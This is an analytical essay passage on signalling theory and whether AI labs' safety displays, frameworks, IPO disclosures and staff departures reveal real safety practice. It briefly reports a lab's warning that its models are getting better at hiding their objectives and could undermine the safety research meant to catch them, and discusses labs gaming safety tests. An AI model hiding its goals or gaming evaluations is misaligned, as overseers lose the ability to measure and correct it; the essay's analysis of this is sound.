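A careless lab that wants to be believed safe can also become careful instead of faking. In the penalty example, suppose becoming careful costs some labs little and others a lot, and outsiders catch 40 per cent of false displays, so faking carries an expected penalty of 12. With a prize of 10, faking loses money, so labs that can become careful for less than 9 do so and the rest stay silent. With a prize of 40, that cutoff rises only to 12, so a few more labs become careful, and all the others fake instead of staying silent. The size of the reward determines how many labs want the display, but whether they earn it or fake it depends on how the cost of becoming careful compares with the expected penalty.

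Rewards also shift effort within a lab. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying more for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, because the employee's time is limited. A teacher whose bonus depends on test scores will spend more time on past papers and less on encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the employer may do better to pay a flat salary than to reward the measurable task. A lab's safety team faces much the same problem. If its budget depends on published test scores, someone who wants to spend three months investigating an odd behaviour that no test covers will have trouble getting permission.

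This effect reverses when work on one task helps with the other. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give a case in which the evaluator rewards only a symptom of quality, but people improve anyway because raising the symptom together with its cause takes less effort than raising the symptom alone. They define improvement as a response that raises true quality, and gaming as one that raises only the evaluator's estimate of it. In their example, a software company favours job applicants who have published open-source code, which anyone can use. The policy produces better programmers if writing such code builds skill, but it produces only more published code if good programmers simply tend to write it.

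Careful labs may have been the first to publish safety frameworks, in which case publishing one was once a decent sign of care. But rewarding frameworks makes labs more careful only if writing one changes what a lab does, for instance by giving its testers a rule to cite when they object to a launch. Even a strong correlation between publishing a framework and being careful cannot show whether writing one has this effect. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a reward that causes improvement is at least as hard as finding out what causes what.

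Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask exactly when a score stops inducing real work. Their main example is a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Studying raises both the test and homework marks, while each kind of cheating raises only one. An example with invented numbers shows how this helps with AI labs. Suppose outsiders see a grade for a lab's framework and a score from a set of safety tests. A week of real safety work adds 2 points to each. A week of polishing the framework document adds 3 points to the grade alone, and a week of training the model on the known test questions adds 3 to the score alone.

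The lab will polish if receivers look only at the grade, and train on the test if they look only at the score. If receivers add the two, a week of real work raises the total by 4 points and a week of either kind of gaming raises it by 3, so the lab does the real work. Two measures that are both easy to game can be fairly good when combined, provided that real work raises both and each trick raises only one.

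If each trick brings 5 points instead of 3, a lab that splits its week between them gains 2.5 points on each measure, which beats real work on both. No weighting can fix this, and neither can any more elaborate formula that rewards higher marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if a lab can't do at least as well on every measure by swapping real work for gaming, some weighted sum is enough to induce the real work. So even a crude new measure of AI safety is worth adding if the existing tricks don't raise it.

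Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that evaluators can keep their measures secret for long, because people work out the rules by watching the decisions, and insiders learn them first. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that disclosure does less harm than its opponents fear, because it invites gaming only where people can easily change something that affects the decision without becoming more deserving. By that standard, evaluators should hide the exact questions in a weapons test, because a lab could train its model to answer them harmlessly. They could safely announce that they will check how long the testers had with the finished model, since a lab can score well on that only by giving them more time.

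### Mostly honest signals

In theory, a signal can stay informative even when some displays are false. Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger described a stable state of this kind in 2013. In their model, Quanta Magazine reports, all the strong peacocks and some of the weak ones grow long tails, and peahens accept long-tailed males only some of the time. This can happen when producing the signal burdens the sender, but not enough to keep everyone honest.

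The penalty example has such a state. Suppose the prize is 40 and the detection rate is 30 per cent, so that faking has an expected cost of 10. If one investor in four acts on displays, the average reward for faking is also 10, and careless labs do equally well by faking or staying silent. Suppose also that a quarter of all labs are careful and that investors break even when half the labs they back are careful. The balance then holds if a third of the careless labs fake. An investor who sees the display can raise the estimated chance that the lab is careful from 25 to 50 per cent, which is useful but well short of proof.

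Raising the prize to 100 does not help careful labs in this balance. The same share of careless labs fake the display, but only one investor in ten now acts on it, so a careful lab's expected gain stays at 9. That gain equals the expected penalty for faking (30 × 0.3), so only a larger penalty or better detection can raise it. If being careful costs more than 9, the lab would do better to stop being careful.

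Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, tested whether fully or partly honest signalling is more likely to evolve. They simulated a game in which a chick may be hungry and its parent must decide whether to feed it. They drew 1,000 random versions of the game in which a burdensome signal could keep chicks fully honest, and started each from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of the versions, very few populations became fully honest. Partial honesty evolved considerably more often in a matching set of games with less burdensome signals. Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, found much the same for Spence's model of education, where education rarely came to separate high-ability from low-ability workers fully, and partly informative mixtures of strategies mattered a great deal.

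Some evidence also comes from people. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* mentions a laboratory experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which players with conflicting interests settled into partly informative communication. The idea is harder to test in wild birds. Hugh Drummond, who studies blue-footed boobies, told Quanta Magazine that parents sometimes ignore a begging chick for up to 20 minutes, but may just be waiting for the food to digest.

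Partial honesty has two weaknesses that matter for AI. Kane and Zollman found that it seldom evolves when sending the signal takes almost no resources, which is roughly true of a mission statement. The mix of honest and faking labs can also keep cycling around its equilibrium without settling there. As trust grows, more labs fake safety, and investors stop believing the displays. Faking then declines and trust returns. Someone looking at the industry during a trusting phase could easily think that safety displays were working well.

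Careless labs that copy a safety signal weaken its credibility for the careful labs that built it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, by Sarita Rosenstock, gives the example of harmless frogs with the bright colours of poisonous ones. Suppose a bird loses 4 points by eating a poisonous frog and gains 1 by eating a harmless one. It should avoid bright frogs as long as more than a fifth of them are poisonous, so 100 poisonous frogs can protect almost 400 mimics. If a few more mimics arrive, birds start attacking every bright frog, including the poisonous ones. Early mimics do no visible harm, so a signal can seem reliable until shortly before it fails. Careful labs therefore have a selfish reason to expose careless ones that copy their vocabulary.

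Small exaggerations are especially hard to stop. Rosenstock observes that a shopper will notice if a bag marked 5 kg holds only 2 kg, and will blame the seller, but a vague unit like a bushel can shrink a little every year. AI labs often use similarly vague terms. "Extensive red-teaming" could mean six weeks or an afternoon, and a lab that lets its testing shrink from one to the other can keep using the phrase without clearly lying. If a lab says that outside testers had the finished model for 42 days, a false claim is much easier to detect.

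A new tool can also suddenly make a signal unreliable. When ChatGPT made essays almost effortless to produce, teachers could no longer take an essay as proof that a student had learned the material. Rosenstock lists three repairs: police the students, set assignments that students can't do well on without learning something, even with ChatGPT, or get students to want to learn. For companies, she expects policing alone to lead to an endless hunt for loopholes, and she thinks changing their values directly is close to impossible. That leaves designing demands so that the easiest way to satisfy them is to do the work. One such demand is that outside testers must be able to rerun a lab's safety tests, since a lab that never ran them properly would have to start.

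### "Decoding Intentions" and the dispute at OpenAI

*Decoding Intentions*, CSET's October 2023 report on costly signals in AI, sorts these signals into four types taken from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a study by the political scientist Kai Quek. The types differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later.

| Type of signal | When the sender pays | An example from CSET | How a careless lab could still send it |
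|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Break the promise when the gain exceeds the embarrassment |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | A large investment in testing facilities | Build the facilities and ignore the results |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems | Pay each year and treat it as advertising |
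| Reducible costs | Now, with some of it recoverable later | Investment in models whose workings people can understand | Recover the money through a better product |

The penalty example suggests that some of these types deserve more trust than others. Tying hands penalizes later carelessness, and so does a reducible cost, such as a deposit, that the sender recovers only by behaving well. Sunk and instalment costs fall equally on labs that keep their promises and labs that don't. They distinguish these labs only if careful labs have more to gain from being believed, and Patell and Guest give reasons to expect the opposite when the prize is very large.

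In a report, CSET compared safety signals from two AI companies and judged Anthropic's more successful than OpenAI's. When OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a "system card", a long document about the risks it had found and what it had done about them. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT four months before GPT-4 had set off a rush among its competitors, which drowned out the system card's message. By waiting, Anthropic gave up revenue and avoided adding to the rush.

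The report classed Anthropic's lost revenue as an instalment cost, which is a less reliable type than the praise might suggest. A careless lab that was planning further ahead could have accepted the same loss to look responsible. But a careful lab loses less by waiting, which supports the report's reading. If it believes an early release would set off a dangerous race, and cares about that, it values the delay itself as well as the reputation, which is all a careless lab would gain.

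Anthropic did something similar, much more publicly, on 7 April 2026. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. It gave selected technology companies access so that they could repair their defences first. Readers of the card could see the evidence for the decision, whereas in 2023 people mostly had to take Anthropic's word for why it had waited. But the limited release also gave Anthropic some valuable partners, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it gave up overall.

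*Decoding Intentions* caused a dispute at OpenAI because its co-author Helen Toner sat on the company's board. Futurism, relaying the New York Times, reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman reprimanded Toner in an email for putting the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI over a data breach. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a New Yorker account, from a source familiar with the events, that Altman then set board members against one another to try to force Toner out. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

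The report was probably not the main cause of the dismissal. According to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*, Toner later said that worries about Altman's conduct and truthfulness had already led to talk of removing him in late October. She also denied that the board had wanted to slow down OpenAI's work, in a statement that Robison (2023) quotes in Fortune. Altman's complaint about the report had some force, since regulators might well give a director's public criticism more weight than an outsider's. That extra weight also made Toner's judgement useful to readers with no other inside view of the company. After November, OpenAI no longer had a director who published such comparisons.

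## Do investors, customers and staff reward safety or its appearance?

In the growth formula, β was the reward a lab receives for each unit of displayed safety. Every value for it so far has been invented, and real values are hard to find. Anthropic is the large lab best known for safety, but it also sells some of the most capable models and its revenue has grown very fast, so an investor, a customer or an engineer could choose it without considering safety. The ideal comparison would be between two labs that differ only in how safe they look. No such pair exists, so most of the evidence consists of choices with several possible explanations.

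### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO) on 26 October 2026. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company describes its legal form, which requires it to balance shareholders' returns against a public benefit, as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Anthropic says in the prospectus that a specialist team examines each new model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company may then delay the release, restrict access or keep the model from general use, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. An investor could take this as a sign of good management or as a warning that some quarters will be bad.

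About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing deal with threats to the business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its models now write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could damage the research meant to catch it. The models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so the company expects that it may become less able to measure how well they follow its intentions. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

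Anthropic also counts its reputation for safety among its risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports the company's warning that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. The company still expects to keep taking such positions.

State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued in September, before Anthropic filed its prospectus, that talk of extinction had set the company apart from its rivals and had been commercially useful. Because a misleading statement in a prospectus can lead to a lawsuit, State of AI predicted that the company would describe the danger there in ordinary business terms, such as regulation, reputation and liability. This was partly right, though the prospectus did use the word "existential".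 In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) observed that the word appeared only briefly and in the passive voice, and thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic seems to have judged that investors wanted to hear about a large mission and a fairly normal company. If it had thought they would pay extra for a lab willing to lose money over safety, it would have advertised that willingness. But this is one reader's interpretation, and lawyers tend to make the language of any prospectus bland.

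### A record offering

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November, above its proposed range, and raised more than $81.3 billion. That was the largest sum any company had raised at the start of an IPO, and the price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). The company set aside up to a fifth of the shares for small investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). The next day the shares opened at $111.50 and briefly reached $114.99 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed just above $97, up 17 per cent on the offer price, while US share indexes were hitting seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

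So the warnings did not keep investors away, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone paid extra for the safety reputation. Anthropic lost more than $300 billion of market value between the day's high and its close, although the public learned nothing new about its testing in those hours. Swings that large would hide a safety premium of a few per cent. CBS News quotes a comment attributing the volatility to wildly different opinions about how profitable the company will be.

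Professional assessments before the sale support the same conclusion. In June, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 on a five-part scorecard. Revenue quality counted for 25 per cent, computing independence for 15, and capital efficiency, governance and the durability of the company's advantage for 20 each. Safety was not scored separately, though the governance score may have reflected it slightly. Anthropic scored highest on revenue quality, at 9.2, because businesses supplied 80 per cent of its revenue and more than 1,000 of them had contracts worth over $1 million a year. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) likewise credits Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers.

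Revenue news does affect Anthropic's value. Its third-quarter revenue was about $16.8 billion, up roughly 45 per cent in three months, which was slow growth by its own standards. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, that the news lowered the company's expected value by about 4 per cent. Someone could make the same estimate for the days around a safety researcher's resignation or a bad test result. That would take little effort and would test β better than the offering itself.

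For a rough comparison with other funding rounds, the table sorts four companies by whether safety was their founding purpose and by how much of a business they had when they raised money.

| | Large existing business | Little to judge except the founders |
|---|---|---|
| Founded for safety | Anthropic: $81.3 billion (November 2026) | Safe Superintelligence: $7 billion (by August 2026) |
| Founded for something else | SpaceX, owner of the AI lab xAI: $75 billion (June 2026) | Thinking Machines Lab: $2 billion (July 2025) |

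Safe Superintelligence, which raised its money without publishing a model, is the clearest case of investors paying for something other than visible safety practices. Reuters reported in September 2024 that it had raised $1 billion, three months after its launch and with about ten employees. Investors would probably have backed its co-founder Ilya Sutskever whatever the company was called, because he had helped to produce some of the most important results in modern AI, though the company's name and mission may have helped. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab before it had released a product and without making safety its main purpose.

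Nvidia's later investment in the lab is even harder to interpret as a reward for safety, because Nvidia may get some of the money back through orders for its chips.

Investors reacted more clearly when safety threatened to slow AI development. In September 2026, four leading US labs endorsed a possible pause in AI development after a series of hacking incidents. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that global markets dipped the following Monday as investors considered what a slowdown would do to growth. An industry-wide pause is far bigger than one lab testing for an extra month, so the dip can't be used to estimate the cost of ordinary caution. But it does suggest that investors who are comfortable with labs' warnings may be less comfortable with labs acting on them. The technology investor Gavin Baker thought that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was surely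 sincere in proposing new regulation, and also that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run.

### Investors who asked about delays

Some people responsible for public pension money did ask about actual safety practices. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, urged Anthropic to pause its IPO until it had dealt with concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, urged caution on 10 November. It had already asked Morgan Stanley, one of the banks handling the IPO, to postpone it. *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether Anthropic's safety controls had kept up with its models' abilities and how the new money would affect the risks.

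Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026) describes a letter from officials in Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico. They asked for an account of how Anthropic would manage the existential risks it had described, and for changes to its governance. The most useful request was for a commitment to publish how delayed model releases could affect its revenue, cash flow, debt payments and profits. This financial effect is the cost of practice, c in the growth formula, and outsiders rarely see it. A lab that has worked out what a delay would cost, and has kept enough money to survive one, is better placed to delay a release.

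Sharma suggests much the same test for company boards. Before approving a launch, directors would have the finance chief model a 90-day delay, including continuing computing bills, promises to customers and the effect on executives' pay. They would also settle in advance who can stop a release and what happens to a manager who goes ahead anyway. A careless lab could write such a plan too, but it would find it awkward to explain why it now ruled out a delay that it had called affordable months earlier.

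These requests did not visibly reduce demand, since Anthropic sold its shares above the proposed range days later. Not all of them were prompted by its safety claims. In June, Levine and Maryland's comptroller, Brooke Lierman, had joined other public finance officials and pension funds in signing a letter that pressed SpaceX to strengthen its governance before its own listing (signatories listed in Maryland Comptroller, 2026). Large shareholders often object to founders who keep control, whatever the company makes. Only the request about delayed releases was specific to a lab that says it may hold back its products.

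### Customers and two meanings of "safe"

A bank that buys an AI model wants it to keep client data private, avoid inventing figures and not insult anyone. Its managers may well call this safety, and they can judge it by using the model, which they can't do for the lab's testing for weapons risks. A business that pays more for a "safe" model may therefore be rewarding reliability. This would still improve labs' precautions against rare catastrophes if reliable labs also tended to take more of them, but nobody has measured that separate covariance.

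*What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Amodei has said Anthropic's emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'. Amodei is well placed to know what customers tell his sales staff, but he also has a strong motive to believe an explanation that flatters his company.

The survey evidence is thin. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 600 US business technology managers for its 2024 report on generative AI. Among reasons for moving to a new model, 46 per cent cited "security and safety considerations", 44 per cent price and 42 per cent performance. The three are practically tied, because the margin of error is about 4 points either way. The first answer also combines data security with every other kind of safety. Menlo also says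 in the report that companies switched from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the latter became the leading model, and the reasons people give in a survey can differ from what made them switch.

Buyers seem to respond to changes in quality. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to a period when the practical quality of its models slipped relative to rivals', including several versions of Claude Opus that people disliked. He also mentions data retention problems and a possible seasonal dip. Anthropic's reputation for safety had hardly weakened over those three months. If that reputation had been what kept customers, the less popular models should have mattered less than they apparently did. One quarter isn't enough to settle this, especially since OpenAI had also released an impressive model.

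Customers also consider price. Olson reports that business leaders, including the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft, have embraced open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, because they are generally cheaper and easier to customise. Chinese start-ups make most of the best ones. An American company that builds on one of these Chinese models has at least decided that a US lab's safety reputation isn't worth the extra cost, although some buyers may think their data is safer if they run a model on their own computers.

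The clearest response by a single customer to a lab's caution was the US government's punishment of Anthropic. The company had refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, a category that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the company warns investors that, however the litigation ends, other customers may delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Because the refusal was costly,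 it was a stronger signal of safety than a framework.

### Does talk of danger put buyers off?

Gioino argues that talking about safety is bad marketing because it reminds people of danger. Citing research by the historian Richard Popp, she reports that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements, since any of these might make readers think of a crash. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security amid threats of hijackings and bombings. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. In Gioino's view, Amodei's warnings lead the public to associate Anthropic, and AI generally, with harm.

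Gioino cites polls that show distrust of AI. Gallup found that nearly half of American adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, and in a Quinnipiac poll more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. Amodei says people distrust AI because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases, and not because of executives' warnings. The polls can't show whether he is right, because they don't compare people who have heard the warnings with people who haven't. Use of AI keeps climbing despite the distrust, so distrust is a poor guide to purchases.

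The airline comparison is also weaker for business software. Passengers worry about dying on the plane they board, but a manager who picks Claude to process invoices is personally no more exposed to an AI catastrophe than if they had picked a competitor's model.

Even if the warnings do frighten buyers, the effect on selection depends on which labs those buyers avoid, because selection in Price's equation depends on relative growth. If Anthropic's warnings reduce every lab's sales by 10 per cent, the industry shrinks but each lab keeps the same share of it. If buyers decide that all AI is dangerous but trust the lab that admits it, Anthropic gains share. It loses share only if people blame the lab that gives the warning. The polls don't distinguish between these three cases.

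To test whether customers reward a lab's safety work, researchers could show purchasing managers pairs of models with the same price and the same scores on office tasks, then vary what the managers read about each lab's testing, warnings and data protection. The managers' choices would show how much extra, if anything, they would pay for each. Until someone runs such a study or finds equivalent purchasing data, the claim that customers reward a lab's work on catastrophic risks rests mostly on what labs and their investors say.

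### Staff can look inside

Job applicants know roughly what investors know, plus whatever friends at the lab tell them. After joining, they see which tests the lab skips and who wins arguments about launch dates, and they can then stay or leave, perhaps for a rival. For most staff, safety practice is therefore closer to what economists call an *experience good*, such as a restaurant meal, whose quality buyers learn after paying. Whether employees stay or leave after a year should be better evidence of a lab's safety practice than what attracted them to it.

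The best-known figures on staff come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's job histories. In its 2025 report on technology talent, 80 per cent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. These figures are consistent with the idea that a lab founded on safety attracts people and keeps them once they have seen how it works.

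These figures also fit explanations other than safety. DeepMind belongs to an advertising company, yet its retention rate was within 2 points of Anthropic's. Flows between firms also depend on their size. If the eightfold figure compares numbers of people, and OpenAI had three times as many engineers to lose, an individual OpenAI engineer was only about 2.7 times as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer. A funding round in March 2025 valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, against about $1.5 trillion at the offering twenty months later. Employees who expected even a fraction of that growth had a strong financial reason to stay, whatever they thought of the company's safety testing.

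A lab's overall retention rate may reveal little about safety. Suppose every lab loses 10 per cent of its staff a year for ordinary reasons, so 81 per cent remain after two years. At a careless lab, staff who joined for safety leave at three times that rate, so only 49 per cent of them remain. If they make up a fifth of the staff, the lab's overall retention falls from 81 to about 75 per cent. This 6-point drop is less than half the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, and a modest difference in pay could hide it. The retention rate of safety staff alone would be much more informative, and labs could publish it.

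In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers, and about 70 per cent wanted society to give more priority to safety research. Surveys like this don't show whether researchers would accept a lower salary to work at a lab that does it well. The evidence that they make that trade, for example by turning down a better-paid offer from a lab they thought careless, is mainly anecdotal.

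### Jacob Coxon

One unusually complete anecdote concerns Jacob Coxon, aged 27, who had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. State of AI reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that he joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. On 8 September he resigned and left the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself.

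Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A spokesperson cited the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and said the company would support a lawful, verifiable way for the whole industry to pace its releases.

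Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly sided with Coxon. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He added that the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, named commercial pressure as one reason that companies keep developing AI despite such beliefs.

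Some sceptics suspected a publicity stunt before the listing. State of AI finds this implausible, since no bank preparing a share sale wants a senior employee to announce that the company has no plan for its gravest risk. That seems right, though a company may benefit from a general impression that its product is dangerous.

Anthropic's reputation for safety attracted Coxon, a researcher any lab might have wanted, but this reward for displayed safety ended within months. Coxon told the Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere and hard to protect while competitors were moving. That complaint is about how hard it is to be cautious in a race, and it gives little support to the idea that the display was fake. Hubinger, who had at least as good a view of the inside, shared the fear and stayed, so well-informed people can agree about a lab's practice and still disagree about whether to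 keep rewarding it.

### The OpenAI dismissals

What staff know about a lab's safety practices helps people outside the lab only if it reaches them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.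 OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

Both accounts could be partly true. A lab has good reasons to restrict some information, and it can also enforce a reasonable rule most strictly against people it finds inconvenient. To judge what happened here, an outsider would need to see the policy and the messages to METR, and know roughly how OpenAI treats similar breaches by staff who don't work on safety.

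Whatever the reason, colleagues will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators, at least until they know exactly what they may disclose. They will then withhold some careful disclosures as well as careless ones. Researchers who care about contact with outsiders may also look for work elsewhere, and a lab with clearer rules could attract them without changing its own testing.

The day before the announcement, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), which urged safety-minded staff to leave. Experienced researchers are scarce, so their departure takes away a reward that labs need. It also changes who remains. Suppose that 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees would object to a rushed launch. If half of them leave and the lab does not replace them, the objectors' share falls from 20 to 11 per cent, and the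 next rushed launch meets less resistance.

Little is lost when the objectors leave if they had no influence over launches. In that case, their main effect may have been to reassure investors, customers and new recruits, and their departure makes the lab's public image a little more accurate. But if they have been winning arguments about test schedules, outsiders would lose a protection they didn't know they had. The people deciding whether to follow Bengio's advice are among the few who can tell whether objectors have influence at their lab.

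## How well do published safety promises predict what labs do?

Estimating the correlation between displayed and actual safety requires measuring both at every lab. Researchers have measured displayed safety several times by scoring what companies publish. They have found actual safety practices much harder to measure, and their evidence about those practices comes largely from the same companies' documents.

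### Scoring what companies publish

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had joined them a year later. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find faults, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies against 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 52 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights.

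A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have done the work without describing it. Few of the commitments included a promise to publish anything, and a lab has good reason not to reveal how it protects its model weights from theft. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks on the four indicators for labelling AI-generated images and audio, which are worth 13 percentage points, many of them because they generated neither. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

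The commitments were also vague. Two scorers working separately agreed on only 363 of the 480 scores before discussing the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree on about 240, because the questions were yes-or-no and the average score was near 50 per cent.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower question of what the frameworks commit companies to. The study, since updated, covers the twelve companies that published a framework after promising one at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six others made the promise but published nothing. The researchers scored each document on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries like aviation and nuclear power, and gave fewer points for "we may consider" than for "we will". The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored 34 per cent, OpenAI 33 and Cohere 8. A company that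 copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most could promise much more just by using provisions that other companies have already published.

The scores cover only promises, so a lab would score well if it published a detailed document and ignored it, or badly if it tested carefully but published a thin one. xAI, for instance, committed to sharing test results and then released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that smaller developers face less pressure to carry out what they write. A company that never expects to build a dangerous model gives up little by promising to pause if it does.

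### What expert reviewers add

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, uses a wider range of evidence. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using news reports and benchmark results as well as the companies' own documents. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. No company received a grade above C+.

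| Company | White House pledges (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, out of 4.3 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 (D+) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
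| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 (F) |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |

Of the other companies in the index, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The five companies that answered took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also earns credit directly and supplies evidence for other grades. If reviewers had weighted all ten indicators in the same area as this one equally, full marks on it would have added about 0.07 to a company's overall score. Z.ai answered the survey and finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

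The institute also has firm views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share its concern about catastrophic risk, and that Mistral objects that the method penalises models anyone can download and adapt. That objection may partly explain why Mistral ranked last, but not why it has no published framework.

The index calls stated commitments an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice, but its evidence is narrower than that claim. The reviewers compared what leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say about safety with how their companies behave commercially and respond to proposed laws. A company that lobbies against a safety bill may still test its models properly.

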